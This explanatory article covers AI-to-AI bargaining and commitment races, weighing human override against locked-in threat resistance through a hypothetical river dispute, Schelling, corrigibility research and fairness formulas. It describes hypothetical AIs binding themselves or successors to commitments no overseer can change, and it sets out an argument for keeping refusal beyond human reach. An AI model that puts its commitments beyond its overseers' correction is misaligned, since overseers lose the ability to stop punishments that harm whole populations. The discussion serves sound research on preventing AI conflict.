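# Human ability to back down as protection against catastrophic escalation between AI systems

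## What does it mean for humans to be able to make an AI back down?

An AI system that bargains for a company or a state may make demands and threaten to punish a refusal. The human ability to back down means that the people behind such a system can lower its demand or cancel its punishment after a dispute has begun. Some researchers who study conflict between AI systems want people to keep this ability so that they can stop a fight before it does terrible damage. But according to an older line of thought about bargaining, being able to retreat makes a negotiator worth threatening.

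### A dispute over a river

Suppose two states, Arden and Boria, share a river, and each has an AI negotiate its yearly share of the water. Arden's AI demands 60 per cent of the flow and threatens to knock out Boria's pumping stations with a cyberattack at noon on Friday if Boria refuses, even though the attack would badly damage Arden's own economy. Boria's AI has made the same demand and threat in reverse. Each AI fixed its position overnight, before it could check what the other had done, and the two demands add up to 120 per cent.

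*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is a research plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. It gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Verification takes time, so both may do this before either sees the other's move.

If nobody can alter either position, both attacks go ahead at noon and both countries lose their pumps, though either government would have preferred to accept 40 per cent. If Arden's water minister has the authority to change what Arden's AI asks for, she can cut the demand to 40 per cent at eleven. Boria then gets its 60 per cent, so its AI no longer has a refusal to punish, and Arden's own threat lapses. Arden loses the negotiation but keeps its pumps. However, Boria has also learned that Arden's minister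 will back down an hour before the deadline, which may matter next year.

### Threats, commitments and the game of Chicken

A threat is a conditional promise to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would also harm the threatener. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats from warnings. Someone who says he will fight if attacked may only be reporting what he would want to do anyway. A threatener promises to do something he would have no reason to do when the time came, so he needs a way to make the promise believable.

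*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or would leave the actor much worse off. A commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Arden and Boria are in a clash because their commitments cannot both be satisfied.

Game theorists call a standoff like the Friday deadline Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the table, one point is one per cent of the river, a ruined pumping network counts as −100, and Arden's result is listed first. If both settle for 40, they split the remaining 20.

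| | Boria settles for 40 | Boria holds at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden settles for 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Arden holds at 60** | 60, 40 | −100, −100 |

This game is Chicken because winning beats a tie, a tie beats yielding, and yielding beats the crash; the exact payoffs don't matter for that. If Arden thinks Boria will hold with probability *p*, then holding is worth 60 − 160*p* to Arden and settling is worth 50 − 10*p*. Holding is better only when *p* is below 1/15, or about 7 per cent. Each side therefore wants to make its opponent nearly certain that it will hold. A driver can do this by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver.

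Schelling's own example is a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. If he simply says he won't pay more, the seller won't believe him, knowing he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling's general claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Borrowing a phrase from accident law, he said that the committed party gives up the "last clear chance" to avoid the collision and leaves it with the other side.

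He also considered agents who negotiate under instructions that nobody can change in time, and whose opponents can see this. The software equivalent is a locked-in stance, a bargaining policy that neither the AI nor its overseers can change once it is set. (An overseer is the person or institution that the AI acts for and that has the authority to correct it.) A revisable stance is one that authorised people can still change before anyone carries out a threat. Schelling also saw the danger of locking in a position. If two parties bargain by letter, and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale. The river dispute has the same structure, except that it also involves cyberattacks.

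People find it hard to bind themselves this tightly, but Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *The Commitment Races problem* that an AI might need only a change to its code to do so. He worries that this pressures each side to commit first.

Schelling's remarks on the size of threats help explain why some people connect bargaining with suffering on an enormous scale. For deterrence, he wrote, no threat is too large unless its size makes it hard to believe, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. He was not writing about AI, but if AI systems could make monstrous threats believable, they would have a reason to make them, and a clash would then lead them to carry those threats out. The most extreme outcomes are s-risks. *S-risks*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes these as risks of vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far, a scale far beyond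 that of two countries losing their pumps. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, adds that many existential catastrophes are bad because they leave fewer conscious experiences in the future, whereas an s-risk is bad because of the experiences it creates.

### Stopping an action, changing a demand, retraining a policy

Whether the minister's order works depends partly on the AI. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Such an AI lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. When it modifies itself or builds new agents, it preserves its programmers'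 ability to correct it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) extends the idea to cooperating with users as well as developers, and to keeping both informed and in control.

Corrigibility need not mean blind obedience. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models allows a model to object, and even to refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but not to lie or sabotage to prevent a legitimate overseer from stopping it. The guidance groups adjusting, correcting, retraining and shutting down a model together as things the model should not undermine. In a dispute like the one over the river, these actions have to be considered separately.

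Stopping an action is the simplest of these powers. Arden's minister could forbid the attack or switch her AI off, which Soares and colleagues call a "brute form of correction". That would save Boria's pumps but not Arden's, because Arden still would not have accepted 40 per cent and Boria's AI would still have grounds to punish Arden for refusing. Stopping is enough when the only threat comes from one's own side. Even then, the time to act may be very short. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2003 the operators of an automated American missile defence system had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system and let it shoot down a British plane.

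At eleven, the minister changed a demand, which takes more than an off switch. The AI has to accept a new instruction about what to ask for and keep bargaining under it, word has to reach Boria before noon, and complying has to cancel Boria's threat. This power does not fit neatly into research on corrigibility. For instance, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) constructs goals under which an AI accepts changes that come through designated channels, and shows separately that these goals also encourage it to allow overrides in the middle of an action. Cutting a demand from 60 to 40 has elements of both. The AI keeps running, and its underlying goal of getting a good deal for Arden can stay the same.

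Retraining the bargaining policy has the broadest effect, since it changes how much the AI first demands, which threats it makes and when it concedes in every later dispute. It is also too slow to use in a dispute that lasts only an hour. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a cycle in which developers look for situations where a model behaves badly, train the behaviour away and search again. The cycle fails if the model is hiding its flaws.

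So to de-escalate, humans must be able to change an AI's demand and stop a punishment already on its way. Retraining cannot de-escalate a dispute in progress, but if done long beforehand, it helps determine whether the AI will accept the minister's order.

An AI can be corrigible even when the stance it carries out cannot be revised. Suppose Arden's government had ordered an attack system that nobody could recall, and its AI had built one. At eleven the minister would be in charge of an AI that does whatever she says but no longer controls the weapon. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often nicknamed "Dead Hand", worked on a similar principle without modern AI. Hammond and colleagues describe it as a guarantee of nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated, with little chance of an override once triggered. The 2015 definition covers part of this problem. If an AI locked a successor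 into a 60 per cent demand on its own initiative, it would be creating an agent that its programmers could not correct, which a corrigible AI should not do. It is less clear what the AI should do when the programmers themselves order the lock.

These definitions also include only an AI and its overseers, with no rival. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) attempts to add one. It works out conditions under which a defending agent stays open to human oversight when the agents are unsure which of two kinds of game they are playing.

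### The argument for keeping retreat possible

The case for human retreat is a composite, with different people holding different parts of it. Put together, it runs:

1. Clashes happen: some AI systems will end up with commitments that cannot both be satisfied.
2. Overseers notice the clash before anyone carries out a threat.
3. Overseers prefer retreat to mutual punishment.
4. The AI obeys, and what it controls is still enough to call the punishment off.
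5. The other side does not exploit the possibility of retreat so much that the gain disappears.

Therefore, keeping an AI's stance revisable reduces the harm to expect from executed threats.

Hammond and colleagues support the opening premise. They expect that actors may make incompatible commitments through AI agents, and they recommend keeping humans in the loop in high-stakes settings. Kokotajlo thinks disastrous commitments are possible enough to deserve much more thought, but does not call them the default outcome. The premise that humans will notice in time depends mostly on speed and attention, and human overseers can be too slow or inattentive.

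The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* offers the closest support on the overseers' preferences. It defines "unendorsed conflict" as conflict arising from a series of decisions that none of the humans behind the AIs would endorse after proper reflection, and it argues that even AIs trying to do what their overseers want could end up there. A minister with only an hour to decide may not reflect properly. DiGiovanni warns that humans in the loop, as well as AIs, might lock in commitments that rule out ways of bargaining that are better for everyone. The corrigibility literature deals with whether AIs obey.

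The argument depends on the premise about exploitation, which is an inference. The table gives an idea of how much exploitation would matter. A retreat that averts a clash takes Arden from −100 to 40, a gain of 140, while Arden loses 10 when it is pushed from an even split down to 40. On these invented numbers, Boria would have to push Arden down in fourteen further disputes to cancel the gain from one averted clash. This calculation leaves out the risk that more threats would mean more Friday deadlines, and the minister might be late for one of them.

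### The argument for locked-in resistance

The rival argument recommends a hardline policy, which refuses every demand backed by a threat, whatever the refusal costs. It also wants that policy out of human reach:

1. Threateners choose targets that might give in.
2. A target that visibly cannot give in offers them nothing to gain, so they make fewer threats against it.
3. An overseer who can change the AI's stance restores the gain, because the threatener can aim at the overseer instead.
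4. Rivals learn of the lock, and believe it, before they commit themselves to a threat.
5. The clashes that still occur do less harm than the deterred threats would have done.

Therefore, locking in an AI's resistance reduces the harm to expect from threats.

The argument starts from a point close to Kokotajlo's, that agents who care only about consequences will threaten a victim insofar as they think it might capitulate and won't retaliate. Schelling collected everyday examples of how being unable to comply protects people. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. Yale denied its instructors the power to change a course grade once it was on record, which protected them from anyone who wanted a better one.

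Schelling's house buyer shows how an overseer could undermine an AI's commitment. The buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can get around this by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet therefore holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has no reason to concede. A minister who can rewrite her AI's instructions is easy to reach and, on a Friday morning, has every reason to concede. Hammond and colleagues likewise argue that some AI commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a motive to hand those commitments over to machines.

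The fourth premise depends heavily on timing. Schelling wrote that obstinacy helps if the other side learns of it before committing to the threat. If the threatener commits anyway, both sides lose. His essay doesn't establish how often that would happen between AI systems, so the final premise, like the one about exploitation in the opposing case, is a quantitative claim that the logic of bargaining alone cannot settle.

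The argument requires only that humans be unable to override an AI's refusal to give in to threats. Arden could prevent the minister from changing how its AI responds to threats while still letting her lower the AI's opening demand or cancel its cyberattack. Boria would then gain nothing by threatening the pumps, provided that the two AIs agreed on which demands count as threats.

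## How can fixed demands lead to punishment that neither side wants?

In the river dispute, both AIs fixed their demands overnight, before either could check what the other had done. Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that a certain kind of calculating negotiator would do this on purpose.

### How the race works

Kokotajlo is worried about consequentialists, his term for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its present options came about. If a rival has deliberately made refusal ruinous, the agent will take the best option it has left rather than refuse out of resentment.

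In Kokotajlo's words, this makes it a coward as well as a bully. It readily threatens weak targets, but it also gives in to credible threats unless it has enough reputation at stake. Usually it does: even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if that invites more bullying. But sometimes the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for this to hold. Then the order in which two such agents commit decides who gets what:

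1. Arden's AI locks in a demand for 60 per cent of the river.
2. Boria's AI finds out. It can accept 40 per cent or lose its pumps, so it accepts.
3. Boria's AI would have done better to lock in its own 60 per cent before finding out, because then Arden's AI would have faced that choice.
4. Both AIs can work this out in advance, so each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.
5. Since neither has looked, they may lock in demands that add up to more than the river.

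The third step causes the harm. An agent that always adapts to what it knows is worse off for knowing about a rival's commitment. Kokotajlo therefore warns against reading "first" as clock time. The order depends on how much each agent has learned about the other side by the time it commits. If Arden's AI studies Boria's code on Thursday, sees that Boria will lock in 60 per cent on Friday, and settles for 40, it has moved second, even though it acted a day earlier.

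The same pressure leads AIs to stop thinking early, since it's hard to think carefully about a negotiation without thinking about what the other side will do. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking a growing pot of money or passing it on. Both do better if they keep passing for a while, but each has a reason to take the pot before the other does. AIs would likewise gain as a group from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each one gains by committing early, so they make their most binding decisions before they have learned much.

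### The 60 per cent example

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent. The problem arises because each AI can lock in faster than the other can verify it. Suppose locking in takes a minute and confirming it takes a day. An AI that waits may discover that its rival has already locked in, which leaves it with 40 per cent. An AI that locks in at once gets 60 per cent if its rival has held off. If both follow this reasoning, they find out a day later that they have together claimed 120 per cent.

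The river payoffs show how easily this can happen. Holding at 60 was worthwhile as long as the chance of the rival holding too was below 1 in 15. Suppose each AI puts that chance at 5 per cent. Then both lock in, and the clash is certain. Each AI calculates correctly, but its estimate is wrong because it didn't consider that the other might be making the same calculation. If each instead locked in at random one time in fifteen, the rate at which locking in and not locking in have the same expected payoff, they would clash in about one dispute in 225. The risk therefore depends heavily on how well each side can guess what the other will do, but the race to commit first gives both a reason to lock in before they can guess well.

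An AI could add an escape clause, demanding 60 per cent unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. However, it might leave the clause out because it expects that a rival who saw it would demand more.

Instant verification would prevent this disaster. The AI that moved second would see the lock and settle for 40 per cent, so the race would end in an unequal deal with both countries' pumps intact. A minister who can lower her AI's demand at eleven o'clock achieves much the same result after both locks are known but before either side attacks.

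### Why AI might be worse at this than people

People seldom carry out terrible threats, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that the same would be true of AI systems. One is that an AI could easily bind itself by changing its code, even to a "grim trigger", a policy of punishing a single offence for ever. As a toddler, a friend of his would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily for everyone, she couldn't commit to it. An AI could also find it easier to convince others that it was bound.

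Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than any human, which gives them less reason to hold back from making threats. Their victims may also be less likely to resist for the sake of reputation. People often stand up to a bully because giving in would attract the next one. But an AI might face a threat too devastating to defy for that reason, or it might not believe that other powerful agents are around to notice its weakness. Brutal threats and destructive fights do happen among people, especially where no authority keeps order, and Kokotajlo wants AI to be less prone to them than people are.

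These claims rest on argument rather than measurement. The points about retaliation and reputation fit a world with a few dominant AIs better than one where thousands deal with each other every day and remember who gave in. Easier proof of commitments could also reduce the danger as well as increase it, since faster proof would shorten the dangerous delay in the 60 per cent example.

### Two AIs that only want what is fair

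Fixed demands can lead to war even when neither side is greedy. In the river crisis, each side asked for more than half, but Kokotajlo's best-known example involves no greed. Two AIs think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and find themselves locked into all-out war.

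Both solutions are mathematical answers to the question of how two parties should divide the gains from a deal. They start from the same information, which is the set of outcomes the parties could reach, the value *u* of each outcome to each party, and a disagreement point *d*, meaning what each party gets if there is no deal. As Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, explains, the Nash solution is the outcome that makes the product of the two parties' gains as large as possible:

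(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also uses each party's ideal result *e*, the most it could get from any possible deal. It is the best outcome at which both parties receive the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*e*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*e*₂ − *d*₂)

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ. Suppose Arden can use all of the river's water but Boria's reservoirs hold only half of it, so any water beyond 50 per cent is worthless to Boria. Each per cent of usable water is worth one point, and without a treaty neither country gets any. The Nash solution is an even split, because 50 × 50 is 2,500 while, for instance, 60 × 40 is only 2,400. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Arden twice as much as Boria, because Arden's ideal result is 100 points and Boria's is 50. Arden therefore gets 66.7 per cent and Boria 33.3 per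 cent, which is two-thirds of each country's ideal result.

Neither answer is a mistake. Both rules choose a deal that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other, treat identical parties identically and ignore the units in which each party's benefits are measured. Nash also required that the answer stay the same when deals other than the chosen one are removed. If Boria had bigger reservoirs, the two countries' positions would be identical and an even split would be fair. Its smaller reservoirs rule out only the deals in which Boria benefits from more than half the river, so under Nash's condition the even split stands. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces this condition, which Demuynck calls controversial, with a requirement that neither party lose when new deals become possible and both ideal results stay the same. Under this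 rule, Boria gets less because its capacity is limited. Each solution is the only one that satisfies its own axioms, so the AIs can't determine mathematically which to adopt.

Now suppose Arden's AI follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and Boria's follows Nash. Arden claims 66.7 per cent and Boria claims 50, for a total of 116.7. Each AI sees the other asking for 16.7 points more than its fair share, classifies this as bullying and punishes it. Each believes it is only defending itself. The choice of standard might be self-serving, since Arden's AI has picked the one that is better for Arden.

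Agreeing on a formula might not be enough either. Both AIs could use Kalai–Smorodinsky, but Arden's might set the disagreement point at mutual ruin (−100 each) while Boria's set it at the absence of a treaty (zero). Arden would then claim 71.4 per cent of the river and Boria 33.3 per cent, which together exceed the whole.

More openness wouldn't settle such a dispute. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same pair of solutions to argue that two agents who both know all the payoffs can still disagree about what is fair cooperation and what is exploitation.

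*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) reports small-scale versions of this failure. In one game, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 4 points and the second player 1, and the other gives each player 2. Maximising the total favours the first option, helping the worse-off player favours the second, and maximising the Nash product favours tossing a coin between them. The paper studied agents that had learned separately, including some that punish a partner for departing from their own idea of cooperation. Agents with incompatible standards failed to cooperate.

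Cooperation increased significantly when the researchers used agents that could switch between several standards. But the more readily an agent cooperates with partners who hold other standards, the easier it is to exploit, which the researchers consider a fundamental problem. If an agent will accept either 4–1 or 2–2, its partner has a reason to insist on whichever the partner prefers.

These agents were far simpler than current AI systems, but *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents built on a range of language models also performed poorly in a bargaining benchmark when the parties' situations were asymmetric. These experiments are evidence of how easily bargaining breaks down, but much weaker evidence of how severely an AI would punish a real rival.

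### Why better credibility isn't enough

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's series on conflict between advanced AIs, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni classify the reasons capable agents might fight even though fighting harms both. The distinctions matter because some of these reasons can be addressed technically.

One cause is private information. Suppose Boria has secretly built backup pumps, so that an attack would hurt it much less than Arden thinks. Boria's AI turns down a poor offer, Arden's AI takes this for a bluff, and the attack goes ahead. If Boria could prove that the pumps exist, Arden would have reason to improve its offer. But the proof might also help Arden target the pumps.

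Another is an inability to commit to peace. Arden may be willing to leave Boria alone in return for half the river, but unable to promise credibly that it won't demand more once its cyberweapons improve. Boria might then prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance, though it would have no reason to fight if Arden could bind itself.

Better credibility helps with both. Agents that can read each other's code could make conditional commitments, such as "I'll cooperate if and only if you are committed to doing the same." *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Di Giovanni and Clifton, notes earlier research showing that, when nobody has secrets, such commitments resolve failures like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party does better by betraying the other. The paper extends the approach to cases where parties have secrets by making disclosure conditional too. Boria's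 AI could then reveal the pumps only to a counterpart that had committed not to attack them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk series mentions fundamental computational hurdles for these tools, and strategic pressures that could make them risky to adopt while several AI systems are rapidly gaining power. An AI might also hand over its code for inspection, but the recipient needs some way to know that this is the code actually running.

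The remaining cause in the river dispute is miscoordination, and perfect credibility would leave it in place. Suppose that Arden and Boria have no secrets and can prove any commitment they make. There are still several deals that both prefer to war, including 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60, and they disagree about which is best. Credibility ensures that the other side believes whatever commitment an AI has chosen, but it doesn't make the two choices compatible. If both choose 60, stronger commitments only make it harder for either to get out. Conditional commitments have the same limitation. They make a good outcome available to agents that choose matching programs, but separately built agents may not choose matching ones. (The series adds that credibility and disclosure can't fix conflict-prone preferences either. An AI that valued its rival's suffering would be an example.)

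Agents can fail to coordinate even when they want exactly the same thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them pull to the left. Either convention works if every driver follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

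A late retreat also resolves miscoordination better than it resolves other causes of conflict. Arden's minister only has to change one of the two incompatible demands, without uncovering Boria's secrets or making a believable promise about next year.

### Would a capable AI see the trap coming?

A highly capable AI could presumably see this danger if people can, and make a better commitment, but Kokotajlo argues that it would have to see the danger early enough. The race pushes AIs to commit before they have thought much, so a mature system could be stuck with commitments it made when it was less wise than the people who now worry about this danger. Another objection is that an AI gullible enough to believe "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for other silly now-or-never arguments, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on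 it.

Others have suggested conditional commitments as a remedy. An AI could promise to retaliate unless it meets a rival with a certain commitment or learns something that changes its mind. In the discussion under his post, Kokotajlo replied that the same problem then arises in choosing the exceptions. Working out the right ones takes a long time. Meanwhile, the AI may realise that some rival will threaten it whatever it does, and then add an exception that amounts to surrender.

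*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It focuses on agents that simulate one another across great distances, though its main idea also applies to the river. On this view, there is hardly any time pressure, because the deadline that matters is the moment an agent looks at its rival's commitment. An AI can think for as long as it likes and commit to something close to a fair share before it looks at what the other side has done.

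The two sides can still make incompatible demands, so the post also proposes making the punishment fit the size of the overlap. In its example, each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each will destroy whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Without the extra penalty, a side could demand 70 per cent at no risk, knowing that it would be left with 49 at worst. Each side's punishment increases the other's, but by smaller and smaller amounts, so the total is limited. If *x* is the percentage each side ends up with, then *x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*), which gives 47 per cent. The clash destroys 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it.

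The result depends on the demands overlapping only slightly. Under the same rule, two demands for 60 per cent would leave each side with only 20. Arden's Kalai–Smorodinsky claim of 66.7 against Boria's Nash claim of 50 would leave them with 33.3 and 16.7, wasting half the river. This is still far better than two ruined pumping networks, but it isn't a small loss, and it happens even though both AIs wanted to be fair. According to the post, superintelligent agents should be able to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps.

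Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. The scheme is meant to remove the advantage of becoming a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent so simple that nobody can negotiate with it. But an AI could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rock that had become one without knowing about the exception. By the post's reasoning, the AI would lose nothing by doing this, since the exception couldn't have encouraged those rocks to form. If AIs adopt such exceptions, becoming a rock is an advantage again and the race may return. The author still thought that graded punishment might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

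It isn't clear that greater capability alone favours the optimists. Hammond and colleagues expect it to help agents that share a goal, like the drivers making way for an ambulance, but warn that it may make outcomes worse where goals differ. In the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda, DiGiovanni also thinks it is unclear whether general progress in AI will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. In April 2026 he reported an informal impression that models were mostly poor at reasoning about changes to bargaining that would leave every party better off, but AI has advanced quickly since then.

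In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, argued that commitment races only happen between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. Suppose two people are splitting $10 and one of them demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky, who thinks $5 is fair, would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander would then get just under $5 on average, so he gains nothing by demanding more, however early he commits. Likewise, if Arden's AI insisted on its 66.7 per cent, Boria's AI would accept about three times in four. Another participant objected that an opponent could use the same method to penalise Yudkowsky for insisting on $5. Each side would then be trying to make the other adapt to its own idea of fairness, which looks like the original race again.

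Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases gracefully, but he worried that people might not build such agents. The standard theories of rational choice are consequentialist in his narrow sense, so developers might build an AI that follows them, or a young AI might pick up the same habits from its surroundings and get caught in the race before it outgrew them.

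Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one particular game, and Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general rule for making decisions. He thought it possible that the best available approach was for everyone to race as cleverly as they could. Kokotajlo conceded that there might be no simple rule, but remained fairly hopeful. He argued that real agents don't start out as pure consequentialists and that they pick up defences against exploitation from evolution, culture or experience. In his view, bullying stops benefiting the bully once enough targets have these defences. He expected AI systems to end up cooperating better than people do.

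Dai asked why AIs would handle threats well if they learned from people or deferred to them. Governments negotiate with terrorists quite often, and future threats may be unlike anything that human instincts evolved to handle. Kokotajlo accepted that AIs which defer to humans would be about as good at this as the humans they defer to. He added that if advanced AI did lead to really nasty conflict, there was a good chance, possibly better than even, that it would happen this way. This complicates the case for relying on humans to back down, because the person who can call off a clash at the last minute may also be the person whose judgement led to it.

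## Is it safer to build an AI that never yields to threats?

One way to keep an overseer's bad judgement out of a dispute is to build a hardline AI, which nobody can persuade to yield to a threat. The hope is that rivals who know this will rarely threaten it.

### How refusal deters

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's savings, but pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, Alice gains $1,000. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $500. So if she is sure beforehand that he will refuse, she does best to leave him alone.

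Once Alice has made the threat, Bob loses $10,000 by refusing in order to save $1,000, so refusing makes sense only as a policy towards everyone who might threaten him. Suppose that all of these people would threaten him if his policy were to pay, that only a fraction *e* would if his policy were to refuse, and that they always carry out their threats when refused. For each potential threatener, paying costs Bob $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000 × *e* on average. Refusing is therefore better if it deters more than nine in ten of them. In the river dispute, Arden loses 10 points by yielding and 150 by refusing, compared with an even split, so refusal would have to deter more than 14 threats in 15.

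That sum may understate what a target loses by yielding. Baumann points out that giving in can do far more damage than losing the amount demanded, because it encourages other people to make threats. A target can also deliberately make giving in more damaging to itself. He gives the example of the United States, which has a public policy of never meeting terrorists' ransom demands. A government with such a policy loses credibility if it pays.

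Some developers have given AI agents a policy of yielding to some threats. A prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instructs a language model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to weak ones. For example, the model should ignore a protester who vows to stop watering his own houseplants unless a manufacturer drops a product. Each of these decisions is sensible on its own, but a rival who knew the policy would make a more effective threat.

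Deterrence also depends on the threatener, which has to learn of the policy in time, believe it, recognise that its own demand falls under it, and act differently as a result. Deterrence could fail even between two AIs that can read each other's code and so seem likely to meet these conditions. Baumann considers it just as plausible that the threatener would provably commit to attacking, and the target would foresee this and give in, as that the threatener would foresee the refusal and give up. He also mentions an argument that the party which is *worse* at prediction has the advantage, since its rival can see its commitments and must work around them. If so, a hardline AI should be as easy to read as possible.

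### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky's rule is to accept unfair demands only some of the time, which is less rigid than always refusing them. Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* explains the rule through the ultimatum game and extends it to threats. One player proposes how to split 10 units, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A hardliner who considers 5 fair would refuse an offer of 4 every time.

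If the proposer offers *s* and the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects to keep (10 − *s*) × *p* on average. To hold this below the fair share of 5, the responder needs *p* < 5/(10 − *s*). For an offer of 4, the limit is 5/6, as in Yudkowsky's $10 example.

The table applies the same formula to lower offers. For comparison, the last column shows how often human players accepted each offer, according to the reference article *Ultimatum Game*.

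| Offer | Accept with probability just under | Responder expects | Average amount destroyed | Acceptance by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (always accept) | 5.00 | 0 | 96% |
| 4 | 5/6 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 79% |
| 3 | 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 45% |
| 2 | 5/8 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 27% |
| 1 | 5/9 | 0.56 | 4.44 | 20% |

People turn down low offers much more often than the rule requires. Against them, a proposer would average slightly less by offering 4 (4.74) than by offering 5 (4.80). Players who scored well on a test of careful thinking were easier to exploit. They accepted an offer of 4 about 92 per cent of the time, judging by a graph in the same article, so a proposer would average about 5.5 by offering them 4, compared with 4.95 from an even split.

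The prospect of refusal seems to restrain language models too. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had models play the game and found that some made very generous offers. The models' reasoning showed that these apparently altruistic offers reflected the risk of rejection.

Refusing a threat hurts the threatener more than a missed deal would. Let *g* be what the threatener gains if the threat works and *c* what it loses if it has to attack, both compared with the fair outcome. To deter the threat, the target needs to refuse with a probability just above *g*/(*g* + *c*). If Boria insists on 60 per cent of the river, it stands to gain 10 points over an even split if Arden yields and to lose 150 if they clash. Arden can therefore deter it by refusing slightly more than one time in 16. Once threatened, Arden expects about 31 points under this rule, compared with 40 if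 it always yields and −100 if it always refuses.

### The price of the softer rule

One time in 16, though, Arden's AI refuses and both countries lose their pumps. It refuses deliberately, knowing that accepting 40 per cent of the river would then be better for both countries. If it gave in at those times, the rule would no longer deter anyone. Samin expects such refusals to be rare in practice, since a rival that understands the rule has no reason to make the threat.

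The rule is much harsher when attacking costs the threatener little. Alice stands to gain $1,000 and lose only $500, so Bob has to refuse her two times in three. Once she has threatened him, he loses about $7,000 on average. Being able to retaliate would help Bob. In Baumann's extended example, he can press a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after an attack, Alice has $2,500 to lose and Bob needs to refuse only two times in seven, although each attack now does more damage.

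A refusal also has to be final. One of Samin's readers asked what happens if the proposer can make a better offer after being refused. If the responder judges each offer separately, the proposer can start at 1 and raise its offer until the responder accepts. If the responder instead insists on 5 after its first refusal, the proposer can offer 1, which is accepted about half the time, and settle for an even split otherwise, so it averages about 7. Samin suggested refusing every early offer and deciding at random only whether to accept the last one. The reader objected that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as having learned what the goods are worth, and that ignoring such offers would lose good deals.

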